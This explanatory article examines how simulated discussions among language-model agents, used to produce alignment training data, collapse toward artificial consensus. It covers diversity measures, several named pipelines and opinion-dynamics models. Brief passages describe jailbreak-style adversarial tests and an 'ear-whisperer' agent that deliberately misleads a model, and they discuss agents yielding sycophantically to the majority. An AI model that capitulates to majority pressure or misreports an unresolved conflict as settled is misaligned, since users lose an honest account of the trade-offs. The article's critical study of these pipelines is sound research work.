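# Consensus and lost diversity in language-model societies used to generate alignment data

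## What simulated deliberation is and how lost diversity is measured

Simulated deliberation is a discussion among language models, usually with each model playing a different person. Language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and they learn to produce text by training on a very large body of it. Researchers run simulated deliberations to study how opinions spread and to explore policy choices. Some also use them to produce training material for alignment, which means making a model behave as people intend and in keeping with their values. If a simulated group settles on an answer to a moral question, a developer can train a model to give that answer. But people disagree about many moral questions, and a simulated group may agree far more readily than the people it represents.

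### Agents, personas and alignment data

Each participant is an agent: a language model with a role, and sometimes a memory, that exchanges messages with others like it. The model that runs an agent is its backbone model. One backbone often runs the whole group, so five "people" may be five sets of instructions to the same program. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Deliberative Illusion*, write an agent as

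$$A_i = (\pi_i, B_i, \theta_i),$$

where $\pi_i$ is the backbone model, $B_i$ the set of facts the agent starts with and $\theta_i$ its starting position, yes or no.

The role comes from a persona, a description of a person, culture or viewpoint that the developer writes into the agent's instructions. Some personas are a single line, but others are much more detailed. In *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026) built about 1,200 personas from respondents to the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs and values. Each persona had an age, country, religion and occupation, and a high, medium or low position on two scales of values, one from traditional to secular and the other from concern with survival to concern with self-expression. After each conversation, they added a summary of the topic and any change in the agent's stance to its memory,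 which later conversations built on. However, a model may fail to follow its persona instructions. With GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemma 4 E4B as the underlying models, more than half of the personas did not express their assigned values even at the outset.

Alignment data are the examples, ratings or rewards that developers use to train a model towards intended values. *Towards Scalable Automated Alignment of LLMs* (Cao, Lu et al., 2024) describes two main forms. An instruction-response pair is a request with a good answer for the model to imitate. Preference data record which of several answers was judged better. The simplest case is a preference pair, which consists of two answers to one prompt, with one marked as better. People have traditionally written the answers and made the judgments, which is expensive and gets harder as models come to match or surpass the people judging them.

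Simulation could provide such data cheaply and in bulk. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Socially Aligned Language Models in Simulated Human Society*, obtained 169,000 training samples from simulated societies of 100 agents each. They also chose simulation because people learn norms by interacting with others and adjusting to their reactions, whereas a language model learns from its text in isolation. *Self-Alignment of Large Language Models via Monopolylogue-based Social Scene Simulation* (2024) starts from a related idea in sociology, that acknowledging the concerns of everyone involved helps to shape human values.

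An obvious weakness of the analogy with human society is that agents running on the same backbone model share its training, whereas people come to a conversation with different experiences. *Preserving Disagreement* (Sela, 2026) describes such agents as "the same reasoner asked to wear different hats."

### A discussion among five agents

Euthanasia, in which a doctor ends a patient's life at the patient's request, is a contested question, one on which informed people disagree because their values differ. Pew Research Center (2026) found that American Republicans are split on whether physician-assisted death, a closely related practice, is moral, while Democrats largely accept it.

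An invented example shows how discussion can change such a disagreement. It follows the procedure in *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues, 2025), but with more agents. The study compared models that judged moral dilemmas alone with pairs and triads that discussed them for six rounds. In each round, every agent gave its reasons, reconsidered its view if it saw cause to, and ended with a rating. Afterwards, each agent reflected privately and rated the case again.

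Suppose five agents rate euthanasia from 1 (never acceptable) to 10 (always acceptable) before they talk. A devout retired farmer gives 1, a disability-rights campaigner 3, a hospice nurse 5, a lawyer 7, and a widower who watched his wife die slowly 9. In the opening round, the farmer says that no one may take an innocent life, and the widower says that only the person in pain may decide how much to bear. The nurse proposes a compromise that limits euthanasia to terminal illness and requires two doctors and a waiting period. The others praise the proposal and add conditions. By the last round, all five endorse a statement that assisted dying "can be acceptable for terminally ill adults under strict safeguards", and their private ratings are 4, 5, 5, 5 and 6.

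The statement is sensible, and a developer could easily mark it as the better answer in a preference pair. But it does not show that one participant began by rejecting the practice outright, or that another wanted it for people who are not dying. It is also unclear whether argument produced the agreement, because Keshmirian and colleagues told their agents to work toward a shared judgment, which favours agreement before anyone has made a case. Some training methods push harder for agreement. The method in *Learning to Negotiate* (Anantaprayoon, Babina and colleagues, 2026) gives zero reward to a negotiation that ends without agreement.

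Agents can lose reasons as well as positions during deliberation. Wan and colleagues broke the background of each issue into short, checkable facts, marked those whose omission could change a person's judgment, and divided the facts among the agents. On issues from the news, GPT-4.1 agents that all heard one another lost 67.8% of these critical facts within three rounds, compared with 19.2% for agents that heard no one else, so most of the loss came from the exchange. Some of the loss may be harmless, since any summary leaves something out, but GPT-5 judged that the facts the agents collectively retained by the third round supported a misleading picture of the issue in 58.4% of the news cases.

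### Consensus, polarization and fragmentation

Opinion dynamics is the mathematical study of how opinions change in groups. Researchers commonly distinguish three end states, and *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations* (Cau, Failla and Rossetti, 2026) treats them as mutually exclusive. In consensus, all or nearly all agents state the same position. In polarization, opinions gather around two opposed positions. In fragmentation, opinions form more than two separate groups or stay scattered, as the five agents' opinions were before they talked.

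Defining consensus as agreement among "nearly all" members does not settle which of two populations is closer to it. *Opinion dynamics* (Starnini, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) shows that this question has no single answer, using proportions that could describe two towns considering a plan. In the first, 85% oppose the plan and 15% support it. In the second, 80% are neutral, 10% support it and 10% oppose it. The first town has the larger majority, but the differences between people are smaller in the second.

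Consensus also does not imply moderation, since five agents who all give the extreme answer 1 agree completely. Psychologists use "group polarization" to describe a group whose members move together towards an extreme they already leaned towards. This can end in perfect consensus, whereas polarization in opinion dynamics means a split into two camps.

### Agreement on facts, values and wording

When agents discuss a question of fact, such as whether a country's law permits euthanasia, the discussion succeeds if they begin with different beliefs and end with the correct one. But laws and clinical trials can't settle whether a person should be allowed to ask a doctor for death, which is a question of value. Sela likewise treats convergence as the goal in factual and mathematical tasks, but argues that in policy questions it hides the trade-offs people need to see. It calls this failure artificial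 consensus, in which agents choose the same option whatever values their personas hold. This can happen because the agents share a model, or because agents with minority views yield to the majority's arguments during the debate.

Many real disputes mix the two kinds of question. The campaigner in the example may fear that legal euthanasia pressures disabled people to die. Evidence could lead all five agents to agree on how often that happens, but they could still disagree about how much of it a society should accept to relieve others' pain.

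Agents can also agree on wording but disagree about what it means. The farmer might think "strict safeguards" rule out almost every case, while the widower thinks they rule out almost none. Wording may also affect opinion polls on this subject. In May 2005, Gallup asked two separate samples of American adults about it. In one, 75% would let doctors end an incurable patient's life "by some painless means" if the patient and family requested it. In the other, 58% would let doctors "assist the patient to commit suicide" if the patient was in severe pain. The questions describe somewhat different acts, so the word "suicide" may not explain the whole 17-point gap. In 2024, Gallup found 66% support under the "suicide" wording. The name of the practice is also disputed. According to Pew Research Center, the American Psychological Association prefers "assisted dying", while advocates often use "death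 with dignity". A simulated group that settles on one of these names already leans slightly towards one side.

### Measuring the spread of opinions

The average rating in the example was 5 before the discussion and 5 after it. Anyone who looked only at the average would conclude that nothing had happened. To see the change one has to measure spread, and the usual measure is the standard deviation. For $N$ agents with ratings $x_i$ and mean $\bar{x}$ it is

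$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(x_i-\bar{x})^2}.$$

The starting ratings are 4, 2, 0, 2 and 4 points from the mean. The squares of these distances add up to 40, so they average 8, and the square root of 8 is 2.83. The same calculation for the final ratings gives 0.63.

Average pairwise distance dispenses with the mean. It takes every possible pair of agents and averages the gaps between them:

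$$D = \frac{2}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i<j}|x_i-x_j|.$$

Five agents form ten pairs, and $D$ falls from 4.0 to 0.8. Starnini and colleagues note that the method needs only some distance between two opinions, so it also works for written opinions, which can't be meaningfully averaged. *Representational Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Committees* (2026) applies the idea to text. A separate program turns each agent's reasoning into a list of 768 numbers, and the measure is the average similarity of these lists over all pairs. Nearly identical texts score near 1. The measure captures what agents write more than what they conclude, since two agents can reach the same verdict by very different arguments or phrase opposite verdicts in much the same way.

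A researcher can also count clusters, but this requires a rule for where one cluster ends and another begins. The count also ignores cluster size, so one dissenter among a hundred agents counts as a second cluster. The effective number of opinions accounts for size. It equals $1/\sum_k p_k^2$, where $p_k$ is the share of agents who hold opinion $k$. Five agents split four to one have an effective number of about 1.5.

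Entropy uses the same shares:

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k.$$

Shannon entropy is zero when everyone gives the same answer and rises as answers spread more evenly over more options. Wan and colleagues compute it from yes-or-no positions, so its maximum is 1 bit, reached when the answers split evenly.

The table shows the five agents' ratings before and after they talk, alongside those of a hypothetical group that ends in two camps. A gap of more than one point between neighbouring ratings marks a new cluster.

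| Group | Ratings | Mean | Standard deviation | Average pairwise distance | Clusters | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before discussion | 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 | 5 | 2.83 | 4.0 | 5 | 2.32 |
| Two camps | 2, 2, 7, 7, 7 | 5 | 2.45 | 3.0 | 2 | 0.97 |
| After discussion | 4, 5, 5, 5, 6 | 5 | 0.63 | 0.8 | 1 | 1.37 |

All three groups have the same mean. The standard deviation separates the agreed group clearly from the others but barely distinguishes scattered opinions from two camps. Entropy wrongly ranks the agreed group as more diverse than the divided one, because it counts 4, 5 and 6 as three different answers regardless of how close they are. When the ratings are sorted into no (5 and below) and yes (6 and above), entropy falls only from 0.97 to 0.72 over the discussion, although the standard deviation of the original ratings falls by more than three quarters. A claim that agents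 "lost diversity" therefore means little without the measure and the answer scale used.

### When low diversity is a fault

A small spread of opinion is not necessarily a fault, because some populations largely agree. *Trust increases euthanasia acceptance*, an analysis of the European Values Study, reports acceptance of euthanasia on a ten-point scale. Across all respondents, the mean was 4.50 and the standard deviation was 3.22, higher than the 2.87 expected if every rating were equally common. The mean was 6.79 and the standard deviation 2.84 in Denmark, compared with 1.52 and 1.67 in Kosovo. A group of agents with a standard deviation of 1.67 would therefore match the spread of opinion among Kosovars, but would lose much of that spread if it were meant to represent Danes.

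The benchmark is the diversity of the people the agents represent, and consensus collapse is a greater loss of differing positions than those people would show. The definition concerns the whole group because, as Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Alignment*, agents can each resemble the culture they represent fairly well and still be too similar to one another. *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) uses a similar term, "polite consensus collapse", to describe research brainstorming sessions in which no agent objects or offers an alternative, no agent adds a question of its own, and the final proposal only recombines what the leader put forward at the start. This pattern can be identified from a transcript alone, without the comparison with people that consensus collapse requires.

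The agreed group's 0.63 is lower than the figure for either country, but one small discussion proves nothing, because five Kosovars chosen at random could easily give nearly identical answers. Researchers have to repeat the discussion many times. Surveys also mostly record what people think before they deliberate, and people who talk a question through may move closer together too. The fair comparison for agents after a discussion is therefore with people after a similar one.

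Matching human disagreement is also the wrong goal for some questions. Some survey respondents will reject a well-established fact, and training a model to reproduce their share of the answers has no benefit. The same is true of some questions of value. People who disagree about euthanasia almost all agree that a doctor must not kill a patient who wants to live, so five agents agreeing on that is not a sign of collapse.

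## How agents' discussions are turned into training data

To turn a discussion in which five agents agree on safeguards for euthanasia into training data, a developer has to choose which text the model will imitate and which text, if any, it will learn to avoid. Researchers have built several pipelines that make this choice automatically, and nearly all of them reduce each discussion to one preferred answer. Disagreement can be lost before the discussion starts, when the instructions are written, or as late as when the final answers are labelled.

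### Stable Alignment

Liu and colleagues presented an early and unusually detailed pipeline, Stable Alignment, at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2024. They built three societies of 100 agents, each on a ten-by-ten grid. The agents ran on two versions of GPT-3 (text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003) and GPT-4. They had no personas. When an agent drafted an answer, its prompt included a number from 1 to 100 and, if there was one, its own answer to a similar question. Apart from their numbers, agents in the same society therefore differed only through memory and the randomness of text generation.

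The questions, 9,662 of them, came from a dataset that the AI company Anthropic had released for training assistants. For each question, one agent takes the central role:

1. The central agent searches its memory for a similar question. If it finds one that is close enough, its earlier answer goes into the prompt as a constraint, and it drafts a new answer.
2. It sends the draft to other agents within range. A random share of them stay inactive.
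3. Each active agent rates the draft from 1 to 7 and gives a reason.
4. The central agent revises its answer in the light of this feedback and stores the revision in its memory.
5. Observer agents, which run on GPT-3.5 and have no memory, rate the draft and the revision for alignment and for engagement, meaning how much they would like to continue the conversation.

The simulation stops when the product of the average alignment and engagement ratings no longer rises. This rule does not depend on how varied the agents' opinions are, so 100 agents who all give the same well-rated answer satisfy it as well as 100 who give many different well-rated answers.

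Feedback has a cumulative effect because each revised answer is stored in the agent's memory and constrains its later answers to similar questions. Liu and colleagues report that opinions become more consistent as the simulation runs, which they count as progress. They also describe each stored answer as a group consensus rather than an individual opinion, but this overstates the agreement because the neighbours never have to endorse the revision.

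The recorded interactions yield three kinds of training sample. Imitation samples contain several answers to one question, with their ratings. Self-critic samples teach the model to write feedback on answers. In realignment samples, the prompt contains a bad answer, and the model has to criticise it and produce a better one. These are meant to protect against jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Low-rated answers stay in the dataset as text for the model to unlearn or correct.

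The unlearning happens through the loss, the number that training tries to reduce. Let $J_i$ be the ordinary loss for answer $i$, which is low when the model finds that answer likely, and let $r_i$ be its rating. For a batch of answers to the same question, Liu and colleagues minimise

$$J = J_{\text{best}} + \lambda \sum_{i \neq \text{best}} \max\{J_{\text{best}} - J_i + (r_{\text{best}} - r_i)M,\ 0\},$$

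where $M$ is a constant and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. They recommend a $\lambda$ of 0.2 and batches of one top-rated answer with three lower-rated ones. The first term makes the top answer more likely. The second penalises the model until every other answer is less likely than the top one by a margin, and the margin grows with the gap in ratings.

In an example with $M = 0.5$, the best answer has a rating of 7 and a loss of 1.0, and another answer has a loss of 1.5. If the second answer is rated 6, the margin is 0.5 and the penalty is already zero. If it is rated 3, the margin is 2 and the penalty is 1.5, so training makes the answer less likely until its loss reaches 3.0. The formula doesn't include the reason for a rating, so if peers gave a 3 both to a racist insult and to the farmer's view that euthanasia is always wrong, training would push the model away from both equally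 hard.

### What the benchmark results show

Liu and colleagues trained Alpaca, a small model derived from Meta's LLaMA 7B, and asked people to rate its answers from 1 to 10 on a test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Alpaca scored 5.49 before this training, 6.31 after only imitating the simulation's aligned answers, and 7.35 after Stable Alignment. On an adversarial version of the test, the scores were 2.52, 3.49 and 8.23. Stable Alignment scored higher than every other training method tested, but lower than ChatGPT, on all six benchmarks.

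The realignment samples contributed a lot to the adversarial result. Imitation alone brought the score to 6.27, adding self-critique raised it only to 6.59, and realignment accounted for the rest. But the adversarial test appends a bad answer to the question, and realignment samples have almost the same format, so the model had trained on something very close to the test.

In a less prominent experiment that matters more to the case for simulated societies, Liu and colleagues repeated the training with data from a simulation with only one social agent. The score on the standard test fell from 7.35 to 7.22, so the lone agent's data produced about 93% of the improvement over Alpaca. The society made a bigger difference on a test of resistance to toxic prompts, where Alpaca scored 10.6, the single-agent version 11.5 and the full version 13.7. Liu and colleagues attribute the decline to the lone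 agent's lack of opportunity to improve during the simulation. The experiment provides no evidence that differences of opinion among the 100 agents produced the benefit.

### Values fixed in the rating prompt

Despite the analogy with human society, Liu and colleagues' agents had much less to work out than people do. When giving peer feedback, the agents were prompted to judge how far an answer agreed with "shared social values", which the prompt listed as being harmless, free of gender, racial and ideological bias, honest, and helpful. The researchers chose these values in advance, and the agents learned to satisfy them. The human annotators who compared the trained models received the same list of criteria, so their preference for Stable Alignment is evidence that the model met the criteria but not that the criteria were good.

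This hardly matters for many of the questions. Liu and colleagues call the questions controversial, but their worked example is a request for help stealing from a cash register without getting caught. Most people would refuse, so unanimous refusal is not a sign of collapse.

Euthanasia is a harder case for the same prompt. A peer following the instruction to mark down ideological bias would probably rate the farmer's flat rejection and the widower's broad permission low and the nurse's compromise high. The compromise would then win even if nobody had argued for it well.

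Liu and colleagues found that their data was more diverse than two common training sets. They measured diversity by the main verbs in the instructions and the objects of those verbs, which reflects the range of requests but not the range of values in the answers. A dataset of requests to steal money, write a letter and explain a law would look varied by this measure even if every answer took the same moral position.

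The paper is most cautious in its ethics statement, where it warns that simulations with publicly available models may mostly reflect mainstream value judgments, and that some underrepresented groups may need models trained on data from their own communities. The paper also acknowledges that its method treats social norms as static.

### One model in every role

MATRIX, the method in *Self-Alignment of Large Language Models via Monopolylogue-based Social Scene Simulation*, has a single language model play every character in a scene and uses no peer ratings. A performance in which one actor plays all the characters is called a monopolylogue. The model first answers a user's request, then invents a scene around that answer, with at most four roles in the experiments. One role stands for the user and carries out the answer step by step, and the others react.

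The same model also acts as a modulator. It rejects impossible actions, decides which characters find out about each event, and records the harm each action might do. At the end it summarises the consequences, then uses the summary to criticise and revise its first answer. Fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples) then teaches the model to give the revised kind of answer without a simulation.

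With the cash-register request, the scene might include a cashier whom the owner blames for the missing money. If the summary mentions this harm, it can influence the answer even if the cashier persuades no one. A minority concern therefore doesn't need to win a vote, but the model does have to imagine someone who has it. The paper acknowledges that MATRIX only draws out knowledge of social norms already present in the model.

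The paper's theoretical argument also relies on a fixed set $\mathcal{O}^+$ of harmless and helpful responses. It ranks one method above another if, for every request, the first is at least as likely to produce a response in that set. The set is easy to define for theft, but defining it for euthanasia requires deciding the question people disagree about. The ranking also ignores variety, because a model that always gives the same acceptable answer does as well as one that gives several.

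GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred a 30-billion-parameter model trained with MATRIX to the version trained with Stable Alignment in 80% of comparisons on one dataset, and preferred the Stable Alignment version in 4%. Using more simulated roles also produced a higher share of harmless answers. All four alignment datasets contained harmful requests, and three consisted entirely of them, so the experiments show that extra viewpoints help a model notice harm. They did not test whether those viewpoints are preserved on questions where reasonable people disagree.

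The similarly named MATRIX-Gen uses simulated people to generate questions. In *Synthesizing Post-Training Data for LLMs through Multi-Agent Simulation*, Tang, Pang and colleagues (2024) collected 1,000 real profiles from the social network X, had a language model anonymise them, and gave each agent goals to pursue. They sorted the agents into 200 groups by similarity, because people tend to associate with others like themselves. A model then turned scenes from the simulation into requests. For instance, a scene about an IT manager taking a data-science course became a technical question about predicting cars' fuel economy.

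After training on just 20,000 of these request-answer pairs, Llama-3-8B beat Meta's own instruction-tuned version on two general benchmarks. Meta's version had been trained on over 10 million. The profiles widened the range of requests, but the same aligned model wrote the answers. If the farmer and the widower were among the agents, they might ask quite different questions about euthanasia and receive advice based on the same values.

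### Choosing an agreement by similarity

Ding and Ito (2023), in *Self-Agreement*, set out to train a model to write agreements, without the human annotation on which earlier consensus-writing systems relied. They took 1,000 questions from the website Yahoo! Answers. For each, GPT-3 wrote three opinions that conflicted and three that did not, followed by several candidate agreements. The holders of these opinions never exchange a message, so all the aggregation happens in the choice among candidates. The winner is

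$$ac^{*} = \arg\max_{j} \sum_{k} \text{Mat}(op_k, ac_j),$$

where $\text{Mat}$ is a score from 0 to 1 for how well candidate $ac_j$ matches opinion $op_k$. Ding and Ito computed it as textual similarity, using a version of the older language model BERT. They then fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on the winners.

A candidate can have the highest total score even if it neglects one opinion. For example, a candidate that scores 0.9 with four of the five opinions on euthanasia and 0.2 with the farmer's totals 3.8, so the rule selects it over one that scores 0.7 with all five and totals 3.5. Opposite positions can also receive similar scores, since "euthanasia should be legal" and "euthanasia should not be legal" share nearly all their words.

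Choosing the best candidate instead of a random one made little difference. The trained model's average similarity score rose from 0.79 to 0.81 when opinions conflicted and from 0.85 to 0.86 when they didn't. The same similarity scores were used to select the training data, so they don't show that people would accept the agreements.

One of the model's outputs is more encouraging than the scores. Three opinions each named a different country, India, China or the United States, as having the best development indicators. GPT-3 wrote that all three countries had top indicators. The fine-tuned model wrote much the same but added that the speakers still disagreed about which country came first. So an agreement can include what the speakers still disagree about, and a training set could contain many agreements like this. However, the scoring rule doesn't require such statements, and adding one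 could lower the agreement's similarity to every opinion.

### Training agents to reach a deal

The methods above use discussion to produce text for a model to imitate. Anantaprayoon and colleagues instead train the negotiators themselves by reinforcement learning. A model tries different outputs, and training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. Gemini 3 Pro wrote 1,100 dilemmas for this training. About 30% concern high-stakes professional decisions, such as who gets the last ventilator, 40% concern personal relationships, and 30% concern everyday etiquette.

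Each dilemma comes with one of 25 pairs of opposed personas. Each persona is a single directive. For example, one agent may have to minimise spending while the other insists on premium resources, or one may trust only data while the other trusts only feeling. Some pairs differ only in presentation, such as a formal business memo against a casual conversation. No pair sets religious duty against personal freedom, as a dispute between the farmer and the widower would.

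Training on a dilemma goes as follows:

1. One agent runs on the model in training, Qwen3-14B, and the other on a frozen copy of it.
2. They take turns proposing solutions that serve their own persona and take account of the other's aims. To save memory, each sees only the two most recent turns of dialogue.
3. After every turn, GPT-4o-mini judges whether they have agreed on one concrete plan. The negotiation ends when they have, or after seven turns.
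4. If they agree, the agent in training writes up the solution, and GPT-4o-mini scores it from 0 to 5. The score reflects "Collective Agency", an objective that combines knowledge, benevolence, power and vitality.
5. If they don't agree, the reward is zero.

The procedure runs eight times for the same dilemma and personas. Each run then receives an advantage,

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r) + \epsilon},$$

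where $r_i$ is its reward and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Suppose seven negotiations score 4 and the eighth ends without a deal. The mean is 3.5 and the standard deviation about 1.32, so each successful run gets an advantage of about 0.4 and the failed one about −2.6. Training makes the messages of the failed negotiation less likely. It acts on the dialogue and not on the final write-up, so what the model learns is how to argue, and when to stop.

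Under the judge's instructions, a discussion fails if one agent gives in unwillingly or if the agents agree only on vague principles. These rules are sensible protections against an empty consensus. But a discussion also fails if the agents "agreed to disagree" or postponed the decision, so two agents that correctly conclude that their values conflict score zero, as do two that talk past each other for seven turns.

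Early in training, the agents already reached a deal on the evaluation dilemmas about 91% of the time, despite their opposed instructions, so there was little disagreement to remove. By the end, they reached a deal about 97% of the time, and the average number of rounds had fallen from 2.3 to 1.9. With responses sampled at random, GPT-5.2 judged the trained model better at resolving conflicts than the original in 63.0% of comparisons, and better than a version trained without negotiation in 72.8%. But on open-ended questions, the trained model won only 40.4% of comparisons with the version trained without negotiation on Collective Agency. General abilities stayed about the same.

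Anantaprayoon and colleagues acknowledge that quicker agreement may reflect premature compromise. They also did not separate the effect of negotiation from that of the dilemmas or the training algorithm. To check the reward, they had GPT-5.2 rescore 100 successful negotiations using the same instructions as GPT-4o-mini. The two models gave the same score in 28% of cases, and the correlation between their scores was 0.24. The researchers reply that the two judges' average scores rise together and that training uses only relative rewards. But training compares eight individual negotiations, and with so weak a correlation the two judges would often rank those differently.

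One of their examples shows that a successful synthesis can leave the dilemma unresolved. A therapist's client has confessed to a crime for which somebody else is in prison. One persona argues for confidentiality and the other for justice for the prisoner. The trained model's solution is to guide the client towards confessing voluntarily. According to its answer, this "ensures the innocent person is exonerated", but if the client refuses, the therapist still has to choose between confidentiality and justice. The judge preferred this answer to the original model's, even though it criticised the original model's for overpromising in the same way.

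Researchers often test whether a model's answers, taken together, cover the range of reasonable views. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) argues that a model can pass such a test and still slide into agreement whenever someone contests a value in conversation. Giving zero reward for an unresolved negotiation trains a model toward such agreement, however varied the personas.

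### Majority answers as labels

In Multi-Agent Consensus Alignment, dissent becomes the rejected half of a preference pair. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate*, had three copies of a model answer a question, read one another's reasoning and answer again. If $\hat{a}$ is the most common final answer, the method splits the responses $y$ into

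$$\mathcal{G}^{+} = \{y : A(y) = \hat{a}\} \quad \text{and} \quad \mathcal{G}^{-} = \{y : A(y) \neq \hat{a}\},$$

where $A(y)$ is the answer that response $y$ reaches. In the version that uses preference pairs, every response in $\mathcal{G}^{+}$ is preferred to every response in $\mathcal{G}^{-}$.

A unanimous group leaves $\mathcal{G}^{-}$ empty and produces no preference pairs, while a two-to-one split produces two. Every pair therefore comes from a question on which the agents still disagree after the debate, and teaches the model to reject the minority's reasoning. The five agents' final ratings of euthanasia split four to one when sorted into no and yes, which would produce four pairs, each with the widower's reasoning as the rejected response.

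Samanta and colleagues tested this method on mathematics, science and common-sense reasoning, and did not propose it for moral questions. A majority is informative in the subjects they tested because correct solutions arrive at the same answer, while errors tend to scatter. The gains were large for models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. The accuracy of the majority answer from three Llama 8B agents on MATH, a set of competition problems, rose from 32.8% to 59.7%. They mention that the method may amplify existing biases and suggest better use of minority reasoning as future work. However, the procedure never checks whether a question has a correct answer, so a developer could run it unchanged on questions about euthanasia.

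### Use by large companies

*Towards Safety Reasoning in LLMs* (Kumarage, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2025) describes a related safety pipeline from Amazon. Two agents, both running on Mixtral 8x22B, work out how to answer potentially harmful requests under five written policies. They take turns correcting and extending the reasoning until one signals agreement or the budget runs out. A third agent, the refiner, then removes steps that are repetitive, deceptive or in conflict with the policies.

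The AIDSAFE pipeline keeps more of the agents' discussion than most pipelines do. Each training example includes reasoning from every round, so an objection that changed the answer can remain in it, but the refiner would remove an objection to a policy itself. Like the rating prompt in Stable Alignment, the policies set the values in advance, and the agents decide only how to apply them.

Kumarage and colleagues also found that ordinary sampling produced poor preference pairs, because the rejected answers followed the policies nearly as well as the preferred ones. They solved this with an "ear-whisperer", an agent that feeds the model misleading beliefs so that it produces bad reasoning. The rejected answers in these pairs are therefore bad on purpose, and training against them is much safer than training against a sincere minority view.

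After training on the data, a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model responded safely to 86% of unsafe prompts from real conversations, up from 31%. Conventional safety training raised the rate to 33.5%. Data from a single model without deliberation gave similar safety rates to the deliberation data, but the resulting model refused more harmless requests. Amazon Science's *Multiagent AI for generating chain-of-thought training data* reports an average safety gain of 96% for Mistral and 12% for a Qwen model that already had safety training.

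Amazon's and Meta's experiments both used small open models. There is no public evidence that either company, or any other large developer, has trained a released assistant on the outcome of simulated discussions about contested questions.

| Method | Source of opinions | Aggregation step | Fate of minority positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Alignment | 100 numbered agents without personas | Peer feedback and revision; ratings against fixed values | Low-rated answers become text to unlearn or correct |
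| MATRIX | One model playing up to four roles | Summary of consequences, then revision | Concerns can shape the answer if the model imagines them |
| MATRIX-Gen | 1,000 agents built from real profiles | None; one aligned model writes the answers | They affect the requests but not the values in the answers |
| Self-Agreement | Three opinions per question, all by GPT-3 | Highest total similarity | A high total can hide a neglected opinion; the text may mention disagreement |
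| Learning to Negotiate | Two copies of a model with opposed directives | Agreement judge, then a score for the solution | Unresolved disagreement earns zero reward |
| Multi-Agent Consensus Alignment | Three copies of a model without personas | Majority vote after debate | Minority reasoning becomes the rejected response |
| AIDSAFE | Two agents applying five policies | Agreement or end of budget, then a refiner | Objections within the policies can survive in the reasoning; others are filtered out |

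## When mathematical models of opinion predict agreement, clusters or lasting disagreement

When agents discuss a question, each one reads what the others have written and then restates its own view. An update rule describes this step as a function that turns an agent's current opinion and the others' opinions into its next opinion. Nobody can write a language model's update rule as a short formula, but sociologists and mathematicians have studied simple rules since the 1950s and worked out which ones bring a group to agreement.

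Nearly all the early models of opinion predicted agreement. In 1964 the psychologist Robert Abelson remarked that a very broad class of models ended in universal agreement, and wondered "what on earth one must assume" to get the two opposed camps that researchers found in real communities. Later models produce such camps, most of them by changing how an agent treats an opinion far from its own.

A small example shows the differences. Three agents, A, B and C, rate a practice such as euthanasia from 0 (never acceptable) to 1 (always acceptable). A starts at 0, B at 0.2 and C at 1. They sit in a line, so B hears both A and C, while A and C hear only B.

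### Repeated averaging

The statistician Morris DeGroot published the best-known rule in 1974. Each agent's next opinion is a weighted average of the current ones:

$$x_i(t+1) = \sum_j w_{ij}\,x_j(t),$$

where $w_{ij}$ is the weight that agent $i$ gives to agent $j$. The weights are never negative, each agent's weights add up to 1, and they stay the same in every round. Suppose A and C each split their weight equally between themselves and B, while B gives half to itself and a quarter to each neighbour:

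$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1/2 & 1/2 & 0 \\ 1/4 & 1/2 & 1/4 \\ 0 & 1/2 & 1/2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

After one round, the three opinions are 0.1, 0.35 and 0.6. After two rounds, they are 0.225, 0.35 and 0.475, and they continue to converge on 0.35.

*Opinion Dynamics and Bounded Confidence* (Hegselmann and Krause, 2002) states that a group reaches consensus from any starting opinions if and only if, after enough rounds, at least one agent has some influence on everybody. B has this influence after one round, since all three agents listen to B. The condition fails when a group contains separate subgroups whose members listen only to each other. For example, four agents split into two such pairs settle on two separate opinions.

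A lemma in the same paper shows why the opinions must converge. The overlap between two agents is the sum, over every agent they might listen to, of the smaller of the two weights they give that agent. If every pair has an overlap of at least $s$, the range from the lowest to the highest opinion shrinks each round to at most $1-s$ times its previous value. A and C have the smallest overlap, ½, because B is the only agent they both listen to. The range must therefore at least halve each round, and here it exactly halves, from 1 to 0.5 to 0.25.

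The value on which the agents agree is a weighted average of their starting opinions. The weights $\pi_j$ add up to 1 and satisfy

$$\pi_j = \sum_i \pi_i\,w_{ij},$$

so an agent has a lot of influence if influential agents listen to it. In the example they are ¼, ½ and ¼, which gives

$$\tfrac14(0) + \tfrac12(0.2) + \tfrac14(1) = 0.35.$$

The plain average of the starting opinions is 0.4. The consensus is lower because B, who sits in the middle, counts twice as much as either neighbour.

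How fast the agents get there depends on the eigenvalues of $W$. An eigenvalue is the factor by which one round of averaging stretches or shrinks a particular pattern of opinions. The pattern in which everyone agrees has eigenvalue 1, since averaging leaves it alone. When the agents are heading for consensus, every pattern of disagreement shrinks, and the one with the second-largest eigenvalue in absolute size, $\lambda_2$, lasts longest. Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues (2026), in *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models*, give the time in which disagreement halves as

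$$t_{1/2} = \frac{\ln 2}{-\ln|\lambda_2|}.$$

The eigenvalues of $W$ are 1, ½ and 0, so the halving time is one round. (Language-model agents converged at about the speed this formula predicts, though not on the value that DeGroot's model predicts.)

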